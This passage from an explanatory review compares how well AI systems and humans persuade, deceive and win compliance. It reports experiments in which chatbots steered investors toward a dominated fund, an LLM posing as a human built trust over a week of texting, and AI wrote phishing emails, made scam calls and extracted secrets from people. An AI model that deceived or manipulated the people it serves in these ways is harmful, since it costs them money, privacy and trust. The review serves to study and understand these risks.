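(x − purchase fee) × (1 − final fee) × market growth

The last term is identical for both funds, so the comparison depends only on the first two:

| Invested each period | Fund A | Fund B | Better fund |
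|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 48 × 0.91 = 43.7 | 44 × 0.97 = 42.7 | A |
| 100 | 98 × 0.91 = 89.2 | 94 × 0.97 = 91.2 | B |

Any market movement multiplies both figures in a row by the same number, so the larger one stays larger. Fund A is better for anyone who invests up to 66 units per period, and Fund B is better for anyone who invests 67 or more. Economists call the worse fund "dominated" because it pays less in every possible outcome. Investors have no reason to choose it, whatever their attitude to risk, so the experiment has a clear standard for bad advice, which real investment decisions rarely offer.

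A random draw decided which fund each adviser promoted. The human advisers earned £2.50 if the investor picked that fund. The AI adviser was a chatbot running on GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, and was instructed to promote one fund but not told how. Investors had to send their adviser between one and ten messages.

The table shows the share of investors who chose the better fund. Of those who had no advice at all, 63.7% did.

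| Adviser | Promoting the better fund | Promoting the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, presented neutrally | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot, presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Lay people with a commission | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Financial professionals with a commission | 82.2% | 38.4% |

When the neutral chatbot promoted the worse fund, it cut the share of good choices by 29.3 percentage points. This was again roughly twice the effect of the paid lay advisers, who cut it by about 15 points.

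Knowledge of the subject may explain part of this. When Greubel and colleagues asked the chatbot's model which fund was better without telling it to promote either, it answered correctly 99% of the time. The lay advisers were much like the investors, more than a third of whom chose wrongly on their own. Some advisers probably couldn't work out the fees, which would have made it hard for them to argue well.

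The chatbots could also mislead people who would otherwise have chosen well. Fund B was better for investors who put in 67 units or more, and 87.7% of them chose correctly without advice. That fell to 70.5% when a lay adviser promoted the worse fund, and to about 48% when either chatbot did. These investors tended to score higher on financial literacy. Among those who invested less, only 28.1% chose correctly without advice, so bad advice could do little further harm, but good advice from a chatbot raised the figure to at least 74%.

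Overall, the advice made almost no difference. Averaged across the two columns, about 61% of choices were good with the neutral chatbot and 63% with the bank's, compared with 64% with no advice. The benefits and harms cancelled out because each adviser was equally likely to promote the better or the worse fund. A real bank has no reason to keep that balance, and if the more expensive fund always earns it more, it can have the chatbot promote that fund to everyone.

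The stakes were also very small. Under the experiment's payment rules, choosing the worse fund could cost an investor at most about 13p. Investors didn't know this in advance, but they could see that only a few pounds were at stake in total. Someone choosing a real pension might check the arithmetic or ask somebody else.

### Telling investors about the bank's interest

Greubel and colleagues expected investors to be more sceptical of a chatbot that came from their bank. They told investors who used the bank's chatbot that another participant represented the bank and would receive a bonus depending on which fund the investor chose. This disclosure made no detectable difference. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, 35.2% of investors chose well with the bank's chatbot and 34.4% with the neutral one. The margin of error on that difference is about 8 points either way, so a moderate effect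 is possible, but the disclosure didn't give people much protection.

The disclosure was also too vague for investors to know how large the bonus was or which fund would trigger it. A customer who hears only that the bank may benefit doesn't know which fund's praise to discount, as they would if they heard "the bank earns more if you pick Fund A." More specific disclosure may not help much either. In the shopping experiment *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 61% of people chose a sponsored book after talking to a chatbot that promoted it, compared with the 20% expected from random picking. Greubel and colleagues report that openly disclosing the sponsorship didn't significantly reduce the effect.

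The bank's chatbot is the fairest comparison for the human advisers, because their commission was public too. When both promoted the worse fund, the chatbot still led the lay advisers by 13.6 points. But investors knew whether they were dealing with a person or a chatbot, and that knowledge may explain part of the lead. They may have been warier of a person on commission than of software, even if the bank behind the software stood to gain just as much.

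### Professional advisers

The financial professionals came much closer to matching the chatbots. When they promoted the worse fund, 38.4% of investors still chose the better one, compared with 34.8% for the two chatbots combined. That 3.6-point gap isn't statistically significant. Only 200 investors talked to a professional, about 100 of them to one promoting the worse fund, so the true gap could plausibly be anything from a 14-point lead for the chatbots to a 7-point lead for the professionals. When both promoted the better fund, the chatbots led by 6.4 points, which is only weak evidence of a real difference.

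Greubel and colleagues planned this comparison as exploratory and kept it small because too few financial advisers were available online. They also relied on people's own statements that they worked as advisers. So the experiment shows that a chatbot misled investors more effectively than lay people on commission did, but not that a chatbot is better at this than a professional.

### Why the averages show no AI advantage

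These results seem to conflict with the meta-analyses of AI persuasion. Huang and Wang, in *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?*, pooled 121 experiments with 53,977 people and found AI about as persuasive as humans overall. Their meta-analysis covers many kinds of AI communicator, such as virtual assistants and robot journalists, and came out in 2023, too early to provide much evidence about conversations with recent LLMs.

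The latest meta-analysis, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), deals only with LLMs. It includes seven studies that compared LLMs with humans directly, with 17,422 participants and 12 separate estimates. The average difference was 0.02 on a scale similar to Cohen's d, which is practically zero. Claude's 7.6-point lead in the quiz comes to nearly 0.4 on that scale.

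The average of zero is not very informative because the studies disagree. Hölbling and colleagues estimate that about three quarters of the variation between results reflects real differences between the studies. Seven of the 12 estimates come from experiments in which people read a single message and could not reply, and five involve GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which are now very old. When the analysis accounted for model, topic and format together, LLMs did considerably better relative to humans in conversations than in single messages. Hölbling and colleagues warn that this could be due to chance because there are only 12 estimates. Their search ended in May 2025, before the fund experiment and the largest comparison with expert persuaders.

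Salvi and colleagues (2025), one of the conversational studies in the meta-analysis, compared GPT-4 with humans in online debates. Schoenegger and colleagues report that when the model could tailor its arguments to its opponent, the odds that the opponent would come to agree more were 81.7% higher than in debates with a human. But the humans GPT-4 was compared with, like those in the quiz, had no special skill in persuasion.

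### Debaters, canvassers and other skilled rivals

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested AI against much stronger human opponents. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, discussed it for about 14 minutes and rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a human or an AI.

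The team found talented amateurs by running a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants and keeping the best. They also hired 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the policy issues themselves and had about eight hours of paid time to research them. The best debaters and tournament winners could earn prizes of up to £1,000, plus a bonus for each conversation based on how they did relative to the AI. In a later round, 43 of the debaters returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The team also brought in canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held around 10,000 conversations.

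The AI side consisted of models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. They used the approach that had worked best in an earlier study by Hackenburg's group, published in 2025, which was to give people plenty of information. On a scale from 0 to 100, they moved agreement about 13 points further than a chat about an unrelated topic did. No group of humans matched that:

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in agreement, in points | AI's lead, in points |
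|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI's lead over the coached debaters is based on its slightly better result from that round. Skill clearly helped, since the debaters moved people almost twice as far as ordinary workers did. But even the best person in the first four groups, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, well below the AI's average.

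The coached debaters matched the AI only when Hackenburg and colleagues held it to the debaters' writing speed and message length. The difference was then 0.0 points, give or take less than 2. The chat software may have added to the humans' disadvantage, because they couldn't paste in prepared text or start typing before their partner had replied. Still, a business that deploys a chatbot has no reason to slow it down.

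The fourth experiment used real money. Canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to persuade people to give the charity some of a £1 bonus. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6p compared with an unrelated chat, and the AI increased it by 21.3p.

Most of these effects faded. When the team contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4. The AI's effect was still 1.5 points larger. The team also gave participants a new chance to donate about four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, and found no remaining effect from either the AI or the humans. Fading matters less to someone who only needs a victim to agree once, because a signed contract or a bank transfer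 stays in place after the victim loses enthusiasm.

### Persuading by leaving things out

A policy opinion has no correct answer that a persuader can lead people away from, so we can learn little about deception directly from the debaters' defeat. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses a task that is closer to deception. A persuader tries to get a target to pick one of three policy proposals. The persuader knows what every proposal would do, while the target knows only some of it. If the target learned everything, it would pick a proposal that the persuader doesn't want. The persuader can win by revealing the facts that favour its own proposal and withholding the rest.

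To mislead someone deliberately, a persuader has to know what that person already believes and cares about. Moore and colleagues tested OpenAI's model o3 in two conditions, one where the persuader could see this information on the screen and one where it had to find out by asking.

The first targets were simple programs that changed their choice only in response to relevant facts, not charm or rhetoric. o3 excelled when it could see what the target knew and wanted, but did no better than chance when it had to ask. Human persuaders did moderately well either way. When people replaced the programs as targets, o3 did better than the human persuaders, but the difference was statistically significant only when o3 could see the target's knowledge and values. This held both when the targets played an assigned role and when they acted on their own views.

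Moore and colleagues conclude that an AI can be very persuasive without working out what the other person thinks, perhaps through rhetoric alone. Keeping one's preferences private may therefore offer some protection against a hostile chatbot, but probably not much. The finding also suggests that human persuaders have an ability that o3 lacked, at least in this task, and that good ones might exploit it in dealings that are longer or more personal than a short chat.

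AI keeps its advantage over skilled humans when the aim is to change opinions or raise small donations by text, but it is still uncertain whether it does when the aim is to cheat someone. Debaters train to win arguments in front of an audience and canvassers to raise money for causes, and neither is much like talking a reluctant customer into a bad deal. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that experienced salespeople and negotiators might do better than the experts they hired, and that people may respond differently to someone they already know and trust. Confidence tricksters usually spend weeks building that trust before they ask for anything.

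## Do AI scammers win more trust than human ones?

Romance-baiting scams depend on slowly winning a victim's trust. A stranger makes contact, often with a text that seems meant for someone else, and chats with the victim for weeks or months before suggesting a fake cryptocurrency investment. In one Myanmar operation of about 300 people, which Gressel and colleagues mapped from insiders' accounts, 87% of the staff found and befriended victims. Senior staff then took over to get the money. Gressel and colleagues tested whether an LLM could do the befriending, and their experiment is the main source for the claim that AI scammers win more trust than human ones.

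### A week of texting

The team enrolled 32 volunteers, mostly from a university community, in what they described as a study of how people form relationships online. Each volunteer texted two partners on WhatsApp for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a trained human and the other was an LLM posing as a human, mainly Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both followed a week-long plan based on real scammers' playbooks, but kept the chats friendly rather than romantic. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. Ten people dropped out, leaving 22.

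Those 22 rated their trust in both partners before learning that one was an AI. On a scale from 1 to 5, the LLM averaged 3.78 and the human 3.31, according to Greenberg (2026), in *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans*, an article in WIRED. The overall score combines four scales:

| Scale | What participants rated | Effect size | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional trust | Whether the partner would want to listen and wouldn't exploit their feelings | 0.70 | 0.004 |
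| Connection | Whether the chats felt close and cheered them up | 0.54 | 0.020 |
| Reliableness | Whether the partner would keep promises | 0.40 | 0.076 |
| Virtual trust | Whether they trusted the partner online and felt comfortable sharing personal details | 0.39 | 0.085 |
| Overall | Average of the scales | 0.64 | 0.007 |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if people really trusted both partners equally. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. The paper labels the effect sizes r, the symbol for a correlation, but they match a version of Cohen's d. This version divides the average gap between a person's two ratings by the spread of those gaps.

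This is reasonably good evidence for a difference in trust. Every participant rated both partners, so the result can't come from one partner being assigned more trusting people. Running five tests makes it more likely that at least one will be significant by chance, but the differences in emotional trust and the overall score also pass the stricter threshold of 0.01 that a standard correction would set. The size of the difference is much less certain. The published figures imply that the overall gap of 0.47 points has a margin of error of about a third of a point either way.

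The gap in reliableness was not significant, but the LLM may still have had an advantage there. With only 22 people, a real effect of that size would miss significance about half the time. The overall score also measures more than trust. One statement on the connection scale is that talking to the partner helped the participant feel less lonely. A participant could agree with that because the partner was entertaining, without trusting the partner with money.

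### The request to install an app

Ten of the 22 participants (46%) agreed to the LLM's request, and four (18%) agreed to the human's. Gressel and colleagues call the rate of compliance with the LLM significantly higher, but they report no test of the difference in the paper or its appendix.

The right test depends on a number that the paper also leaves out, which is how many people agreed to both requests. McNemar's test, the standard method when the same people face both conditions, ignores everyone who treated the two partners alike. It asks whether the rest split more unevenly than tosses of a fair coin would. The published totals allow five possibilities:

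| Agreed to both requests | Only to the LLM's | Only to the human's | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 9 | 3 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 0.18 |

In the top row, six people agreed to only one request, and all six chose the LLM's. Six coin tosses all land the same way about 3% of the time (2 × (1/2)⁶). In the bottom row, the split is 10 to 4, and a fair coin gives a split at least that uneven 18% of the time.

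So the difference is significant only if all four people who agreed to the human's request also agreed to the LLM's. If the two decisions were unrelated, we would expect an overlap of about two people, and the p-value would be 0.11. The true overlap may well be larger, because some people are more obliging than others. But even with complete overlap, the p-value would rise to 0.06 if just one of the six people who agreed only to the LLM's request had refused it.

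The two partners also recommended different apps, the human a puzzle game and the LLM a productivity app. Gressel and colleagues gave the LLM a better lead-in too, by having it mention on day five that it was helping a friend improve the app. By day seven, installing it may have felt like doing someone a favour. The researchers told Greenberg that identical requests would have made participants suspicious. That is a fair reason for using two apps, but the team could have swapped them for half the participants. Because they didn't, some of the gap may reflect which app people wanted.

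Both apps were weak tests of trust. Both partners had introduced themselves as part of the university study team, so refusing the request may have seemed more awkward than risky. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that the stakes were lower than in a real investment and that their compliance rates don't predict financial losses.

### Who the human partners were

Greenberg reports that the researchers described the human partner as an expert in romance scams. According to the paper, the human partners came from the first author's university, had six hours of training over two days and did the texting as part of their regular jobs. Real scam workers described weeks of training to the team, and they face punishment if they miss quotas. Gressel and colleagues therefore think their human partners probably did worse than a real syndicate would.

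That seems likely, but real scammers often handle dozens of conversations at once, which may leave each victim with less attention than the university staff could give. Either way, the experiment didn't compare an LLM with professional criminals. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026), a paper on AI-enabled fraud, mistakenly cites the 46% and 18% as direct evidence that AI already outperforms human operators.

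The experiment, run in early 2025, also did not use the strongest possible AI competitor. Anthropic told Greenberg that the model is no longer available and that a newer one, Claude Opus 5, responded appropriately in 97% of simulated romance-scam conversations. The researchers doubt that this figure covers the friendly early stage they studied.

The experiment also differed from real scams in requiring daily contact. Most scam targets can stop replying, but participants had to keep talking to both partners, so the experiment can't show whether an LLM would keep people replying who would have stopped replying to a human. The requirement may also have put the less engaging partner at a disadvantage, if the chats began to feel like a chore.

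The ten people who dropped out cited lack of time or interest. Because everyone was assigned both partners, the withdrawals couldn't leave one partner with a more compliant group than the other. But the 22 who stayed may have enjoyed this kind of chatting more than most people do. Counting the ten as refusing both requests would lower the compliance rates to 31% for the AI and 13% for the human. The p-values wouldn't change, because McNemar's test uses only people who responded differently to the two partners. If a few of the ten would have agreed only to the human's request, the gap would shrink.

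### Trust in an apparent human

Participants thought both partners were people, so their extra trust in the LLM is a content effect, provided that "content" includes how often and how promptly a partner writes. For the same reason, it isn't evidence that people prefer machines, even though participants sent 70 to 80% of their messages to the LLM and one called it "a very good listener".

Greenberg reports that only one participant worked out unaided that a partner was an AI. Others had moments of doubt, usually because the LLM seemed to know so much, but nearly all of them decided it was human. When it forgot someone's name, people accepted its excuse. Yet when the team revealed that one of the two partners was an AI and asked which, 20 of the 22 participants chose correctly, compared with about 11 expected from random guessing.

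Gressel and colleagues attribute this mostly to hindsight bias. Once people know that an AI was involved, oddities they had explained away look like obvious signs, and scam victims often describe the same experience. But the question had also become much easier. During the week, participants would have had to conclude without prompting that a friendly stranger was software. Afterwards, they only had to say which of two partners seemed more like software, and a faint suspicion is enough for that. In signal detection terms, participants could tell the two apart quite well but had a very strict criterion for calling anyone an AI.

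Nobody tells a real victim that exactly one of two new friends is fake and asks which one it is. Just expecting to meet AIs is much less helpful. In the quiz experiment by Schoenegger's team, about half of the people with a human partner thought they were talking to an AI.

### Phishing emails and phone scams

AI did as well as human experts at writing fraudulent messages, but no better. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) sent phishing emails to 101 people and counted how many clicked the link. The participants, mostly students and others connected to universities, had signed up for a study and expected targeted marketing emails.

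| Who wrote the email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary spam, lightly edited | 12% |
| Human experts | 54% |
| AI | 54% |
| AI, with human corrections | 56% |

The comparison was uneven because the AI tailored each email to its recipient, while the human experts wrote a single email, an invitation to join research projects, for their whole group of about 25. A human who researched each person might have done better, though Heiding and colleagues found that this took about 34 minutes per target. With groups this small, the true click rates could also differ by more than 25 percentage points in either direction. *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (2024) notes that little evidence compares AI and human messages when both are tailored to the individual.

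In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), 70 people rated LLM-written phishing emails as less suspicious than ones that criminals had actually sent. Many real phishing emails are crude, however, so the result is only weak evidence that AI would outdo a skilled human writer.

In phone scams, too, the best AI voices are about as persuasive as human ones. Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, gave 4,100 US adults recordings or transcripts of scam calls, some with AI voices and some with human ones. Participants rated some AI voices about as persuasive as the human voices, and occasionally slightly more so. Overall, 16.5% said they would or might comply with the AI caller, and up to 36% did when the call was about a relative in distress. The best predictor of whether they said they would comply was how persuasive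 they found the caller. But they were judging recordings or transcripts, and someone who gets a real call about a relative in trouble has less time to think and more reason to panic.

### Getting people to reveal secrets

Two larger experiments show that an AI can get people to disclose information, but neither compared the AI with a human. In Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues' *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024), 240 people played a secretary at an invented company and took phone calls from an AI. The AI obtained a secret, such as a password or the chief executive's direct number, from 124 of them (52%). It succeeded with 77% of those who had received no warning about protecting information and 33% of those given the strongest warning.

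Some of these people complied without much trust. One participant gave out the chief executive's number while doubting that this was right, and 35% of all participants said they had felt "somewhat obliged or interested" when deciding whether to share. The secrets were fictitious and revealing them had no real consequences, so the rates are probably higher than they would be in a real office. A human caller might have done as well or better.

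In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 502 people to chat with either an ordinary chatbot or one set up to collect personal details. The chatbots set up to collect details got significantly more information. The most effective ones offered sympathy and emotional support, and they raised little more concern about privacy than an ordinary chatbot did. As in the romance-scam experiment, a friendly manner seems to have made people less wary, but this study compared the chatbots with ordinary ones rather than with people.

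### Why syndicates still use people

All 34 scam insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used AI daily, mostly to translate and polish messages and draft replies. None reported that an LLM handled the whole trust-building stage alone. They described cost as the main obstacle, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for the models.

Labour costs may matter more than any difference in persuasive skill. In their study of voice scams, Heiding and colleagues conclude that the main danger at present is cheap automation rather than superhuman persuasion. They estimate that phone scams with human callers lose money at US wages, while several AI voices could make them profitable. However, scam compounds in Southeast Asia don't pay US wages, and some also collect ransoms from their workers' families.

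## When do people yield less to a machine than to a person?

AI callers have been clearly worse than people at getting borrowers to repay real loans. AI persuaders have done best when they had a case to argue, such as which of two funds is the better buy. A debt collector has much less to argue about, because most borrowers already know they owe the money and the caller has to get them to pay.

### AI debt collectors

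*How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied a large Chinese consumer lender that uses both human and AI callers to chase late payments. The borrowers fell behind in 2021 and 2022, and the AI was a speech system from before today's LLMs. It spoke in an obviously synthetic voice, sorted each of the borrower's answers into one of seven categories and replied from a script. It could state the amount due, warn of damage to the borrower's credit record and ask for payment within two hours.

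The lender's rules allowed two comparisons. One uses a cutoff that applied to borrowers who had been late before. The lender kept those with 300 yuan (about $42) or less of principal left to repay with AI callers almost permanently, and moved those who owed more to human callers by the sixth day after the due date. Someone who owes 295 yuan is probably much like someone who owes 305, so a sudden jump in repayments at the cutoff should come from the callers. Choi and colleagues found no sudden change at the cutoff in the characteristics of the borrowers or their loans.

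Debts just below the cutoff brought in less than those just above it. The shortfall was 4% of the missed payment on the second day after the due date, when calls began, 9% after a month, and still about 5% after a year. The early figures understate the difference between AI and human callers, because about 80% of the debts just above the cutoff also started with AI callers.

The other comparison is a randomised experiment on larger debts. Each month, the lender took a random tenth of the borrowers who were late for the second time and owed more than 300 yuan. Human callers handled half of them from the start. AI callers handled the other half from day 2 to day 5, and then humans took over. By day 5, the AI group had repaid 12 percentage points less of the missed payment. The gap fell to 2 points by day 10 and 0.8 points by day 30, but was still 0.7 points a year later.

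Those few days of AI calls also seem to have affected later payments. Among borrowers who had heard only from humans, 60% missed their next monthly payment, and the rate was 2.3 percentage points higher in the AI group. For the twelfth payment, the difference was still 1.3 points.

Borrowers whose first call came at a weekend, or from an inexperienced human, also paid less at first but caught up within days, so a slow start doesn't necessarily do lasting damage. Choi and colleagues take this as a sign that contact from an AI is uniquely damaging. They also point out that even the weaker human callers did much better than the AI, so an equally ineffective human might have done the same harm.

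### Why borrowers paid the AI less

Human callers had some advantages unrelated to being human. On the first day of calls, they phoned each borrower 29% more often than the AI did. They also put more pressure on borrowers by ringing their parents and colleagues, until April 2022, when the lender stopped all such calls before day 5. The AI's shortfall through day 4 was 13.3 points before that change and 9.4 points after it, so those calls probably explain some of the gap but not most of it.

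To compare the conversations themselves, Choi and colleagues looked at the first call each borrower answered. Borrowers were no more likely to hang up within ten seconds on the AI than on a human caller. But AI calls lasted 28 seconds on average, about half a minute less than human calls at the same time of day. Among borrowers who talked to the AI, the share who promised to repay was 21 percentage points lower, and the share who paid that day was 18 points lower.

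Borrowers also broke more of the promises they made to the AI. Among those who had promised to pay, the share who paid by the end of the day was 20 percentage points lower if the promise was to an AI. Among those who had made no promise, the gap was only 6 points.

These figures depend on how the lender recorded promises. For AI calls, it counted only promises to pay the same day, but for human calls it also counted promises to pay the next day. This inflates the 21-point gap in promises made. It can't explain why people kept fewer of their promises to the AI, because including next-day promises should have made the human callers' same-day results look worse.

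The AI also mistook some other replies for promises. A research assistant read 100 transcripts in which the AI had recorded a promise and found none in 16 of them. Such errors could account for perhaps 2 or 3 of the 20 points. Human callers lost 300 yuan from a monthly salary of about 5,000 for every false entry, so they may have recorded only the firmest promises, which people are more likely to keep.

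Choi and colleagues suggest that borrowers feel less bound by a promise to a machine and less ashamed of breaking it. The calls fit this explanation but can't establish it, because the AI was both recognisably a machine and a poor conversationalist, so the label effect can't be separated from the content effect. Upgrades to the AI, which mainly improved its speech recognition and understanding, give some idea of how much its ability mattered. The most successful upgrade, in autumn 2021, raised the share collected by day 5 by 3 percentage points.

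In the cutoff comparison, the AI's long-run shortfall was only about 2 points for borrowers with good credit scores and larger for those with poor ones. Borrowers with good credit may have needed only a reminder, which a machine can give as well as a person, while those with poor credit may have needed persuasion.

### LLM callers

Today's LLMs can hold much longer and more flexible conversations, so some of the gap may have closed. But no published trial seems to have compared them with human debt collectors on repayment. *Following the Flow the Law Requires* (Pornpichitsuwan, Pachtrachai and Kraisingkorn, 2026) tested whether a Thai LLM caller followed legal procedure, such as confirming that it had reached the debtor before mentioning the debt.

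The closest field evidence comes from sales. Tannenbaum (2026), in *Selling in the Wild*, compared an AI sales agent with human staff on 20 websites that offered live chat. Visitors who engaged with the chat bought or booked 11.26% of the time with the AI and 11.20% of the time with the humans. Tannenbaum's company makes the agent, so the result needs independent confirmation. Similarly, in an older experiment cited by Choi and colleagues, AI callers who didn't begin by saying they were AI sold loan renewals as well as proficient humans did. Both results come from offers that customers might want anyway, so they are a poor guide to debt collection.

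In Europe, Goetze, Clajus and Stricker (2026), in *AI in Debt Collection*, asked 3,514 people in eleven countries to read the script of a call about an unpaid invoice. Half read a conversation with a human assistant and half a very similar one with an AI. The readers then rated the call on scales from 1 to 5:

| What readers rated | Human assistant | AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the information | 4.23 | 4.23 |
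| Fairness | 4.33 | 4.24 |
| Willingness to return the favour, for example by writing a review | 3.91 | 3.85 |
| Empathy | 4.08 | 3.97 |
| Feeling judged or stigmatised | 2.40 | 2.09 |

People believed the AI as much as the human, and the largest difference was that they felt less judged by the AI. That is kinder to debtors, but a lender may lose some repayments if shame is one of the reasons people pay. The study can't show whether this happens, because the participants owed nothing and only read scripted conversations in which the debtor always agreed to an instalment plan. Two of the three researchers work for PAIR Finance, a debt-collection company in Berlin.

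### Games against a known machine

Economists have studied obligation more directly with games played for money. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players do well if both cooperate, but each can earn more by betraying the other. According to a review of more than 90 experiments with computer players, cited in *The art of compensation*, people act more selfishly when some of the other players are artificial. Researchers call this drop in cooperation the machine penalty.

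People can keep yielding less to a machine than to a person even after repeated experience with it. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues (2019) had people play 50 rounds against an algorithm. It was better than humans at getting a partner to cooperate, but only when it posed as a human. When it played openly as a bot, people cooperated with it less than with another human, according to Scientific American's *People Don’t Learn to Trust Bots*. Telling players that people did better if they treated the bot like a human made no difference.

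In experiments first reported in 2021, Karpus and colleagues found that Americans took advantage of an AI more than of a human, though they expected both to cooperate about equally often. Fear of being betrayed by the machine therefore does not seem to explain the difference. In one of the games, the first player can settle for 30 points each or trust the second player, who then chooses between 70 points each and 100 points for themselves with nothing for the first player. The second player has already been trusted and has no betrayal to fear, so taking the 100 points is exploitation.

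In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) repeated the games with 600 people in Japan, and the penalty disappeared. Japanese participants cooperated equally with AI and human partners, and felt much the same about exploiting either. Americans felt bad about exploiting a human but not about exploiting a machine. This supports the idea that guilt restrains people, since both guilt and cooperation depended on the type of partner in the United States and neither did in Japan. But the two countries differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't establish that guilt is the cause. The Japanese results do show that treating machines as if they are owed nothing isn't universal.

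Exploiting a machine might also feel harmless because a machine has no use for money. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, removed that excuse. In their online experiment with 2,905 people, ChatGPT made decisions for another participant, who really did gain or lose by the outcome. People still treated this partner worse:

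| Decision | When a person decided for the partner | When ChatGPT decided for the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting the partner with money | 74% | 62% |
| Cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperating in a game where cooperation pays best if both do it | 76% | 70% |
| Choosing the most popular option in a game where both gain by matching | 69% | 60% |

Obligation can't explain all of this. In the matching game, nobody can gain by cheating, so people probably chose differently because they found ChatGPT harder to predict. They also rated it as less trustworthy and less cooperative than a human, which would make anyone more reluctant to trust it with money. The clearest sign of a weaker obligation is that people whose partner had already trusted them sent back about 8% less if ChatGPT had made the decision to trust them.

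When participants didn't know whether ChatGPT or the other person was deciding, they behaved much as they did towards a person, even though they expected others to use ChatGPT quite often.

People can cooperate with an LLM as much as with a human, even when they know it is an LLM. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, had 1,152 students in China play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with a new partner each round. Partners exchanged messages before each round and could promise to cooperate. Some students played against other students, and the rest played against GPT-4 with instructions to be selfish, cooperative or fair. The fair version's instructions were to seek equal outcomes but put its own interests slightly first.

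Students who knew what their partner was cooperated with the fair agents about as often as with humans. They cooperated less with the cooperative agents, which always kept their word, and least with the selfish ones. Wang and colleagues think the fair agents succeeded because they behaved more like people, who cooperate but withdraw when others take advantage. That seems plausible, though the personas differed in several ways and the experiment wasn't designed to show which difference mattered.

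The students rated the fair agents as much more trustworthy than their fellow students (d = 1.16), yet they broke promises to the agents slightly more often (a difference of 0.23 on a scale for comparing percentages, where 0.2 counts as small). Cooperation stayed level because students reached more agreements with the fair agents. They apparently trusted the agents to be honest more than they trusted each other, but felt less need to be honest in return.

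The review *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) similarly distinguishes responding to what a partner does from feeling obliged to reciprocate. A machine that responds well to its partner can get the desired response without making the partner feel obliged.

### Lying to a machine

If shame keeps people honest, they should lie more when no person is there to hear them. In *Honesty in the Digital Age*, Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche (2018) asked participants in Switzerland to toss a coin ten times in private and report the results, paying them 2 Swiss francs for each win they reported. Nobody could check any single report, but since about half of all tosses should win, the researchers could estimate how many losing tosses each group had reported as wins.

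People lied about roughly 8% of their losing tosses when they reported to a human by voice call, and 12% when they typed to a human in a chat. They lied about 23% when they used an online form and 20% when they used an automated phone system that played recordings of the experimenters' voices. A human voice therefore did little to keep people honest if they knew that no person was on the call.

The lies people told also suggest shame. People were almost three times as likely to report eight or more wins to a machine as to a person, but reported six or seven about equally often to both. A score of nine wins makes the listener suspicious, and people seem to have minded this only when the listener was human. In another experiment, where participants could choose how to report, those who had reported suspiciously good luck in an earlier round were more likely than others to choose the online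 form over the call.

Guilt may also matter. Unlike shame, which depends on what someone else might think, guilt can arise even if nobody finds out. In the coin experiment, the research team paid for the lies in every group, so the harm was identical and the presence of a listener made the difference. *AI increases unethical consumer behavior due to reduced anticipatory guilt* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2023) found across four studies that consumers behave less ethically towards AI because they expect to feel less guilty. Humanlike features reduced the effect in those studies, but the recorded voices in the coin experiment hardly did.

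People can treat humans and machines alike when they face a real chance of punishment. Protte and Mir Djawadi (2025), in *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors*, ran a similar die experiment but added a human or machine auditor that might check reports and fine people for lying. When participants knew how the checks worked, they lied by about the same amount to both. When the rules were unclear, they lied by more if the auditor was a machine, and tended to be either completely honest or as dishonest as possible.

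Clear rules closed the gap, which suggests that the absence of shame isn't the only reason people lie to machines. Perhaps shame had little effect once people feared a fine, or perhaps, when the rules were unclear, people guessed differently about their chances of being caught by a machine than by a person. Debt collection also involves penalties, such as late fees and a damaged credit record. AI callers still did worse than human callers, but many borrowers may have been unsure how or when the lender would enforce those penalties.

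### Belief and obligation

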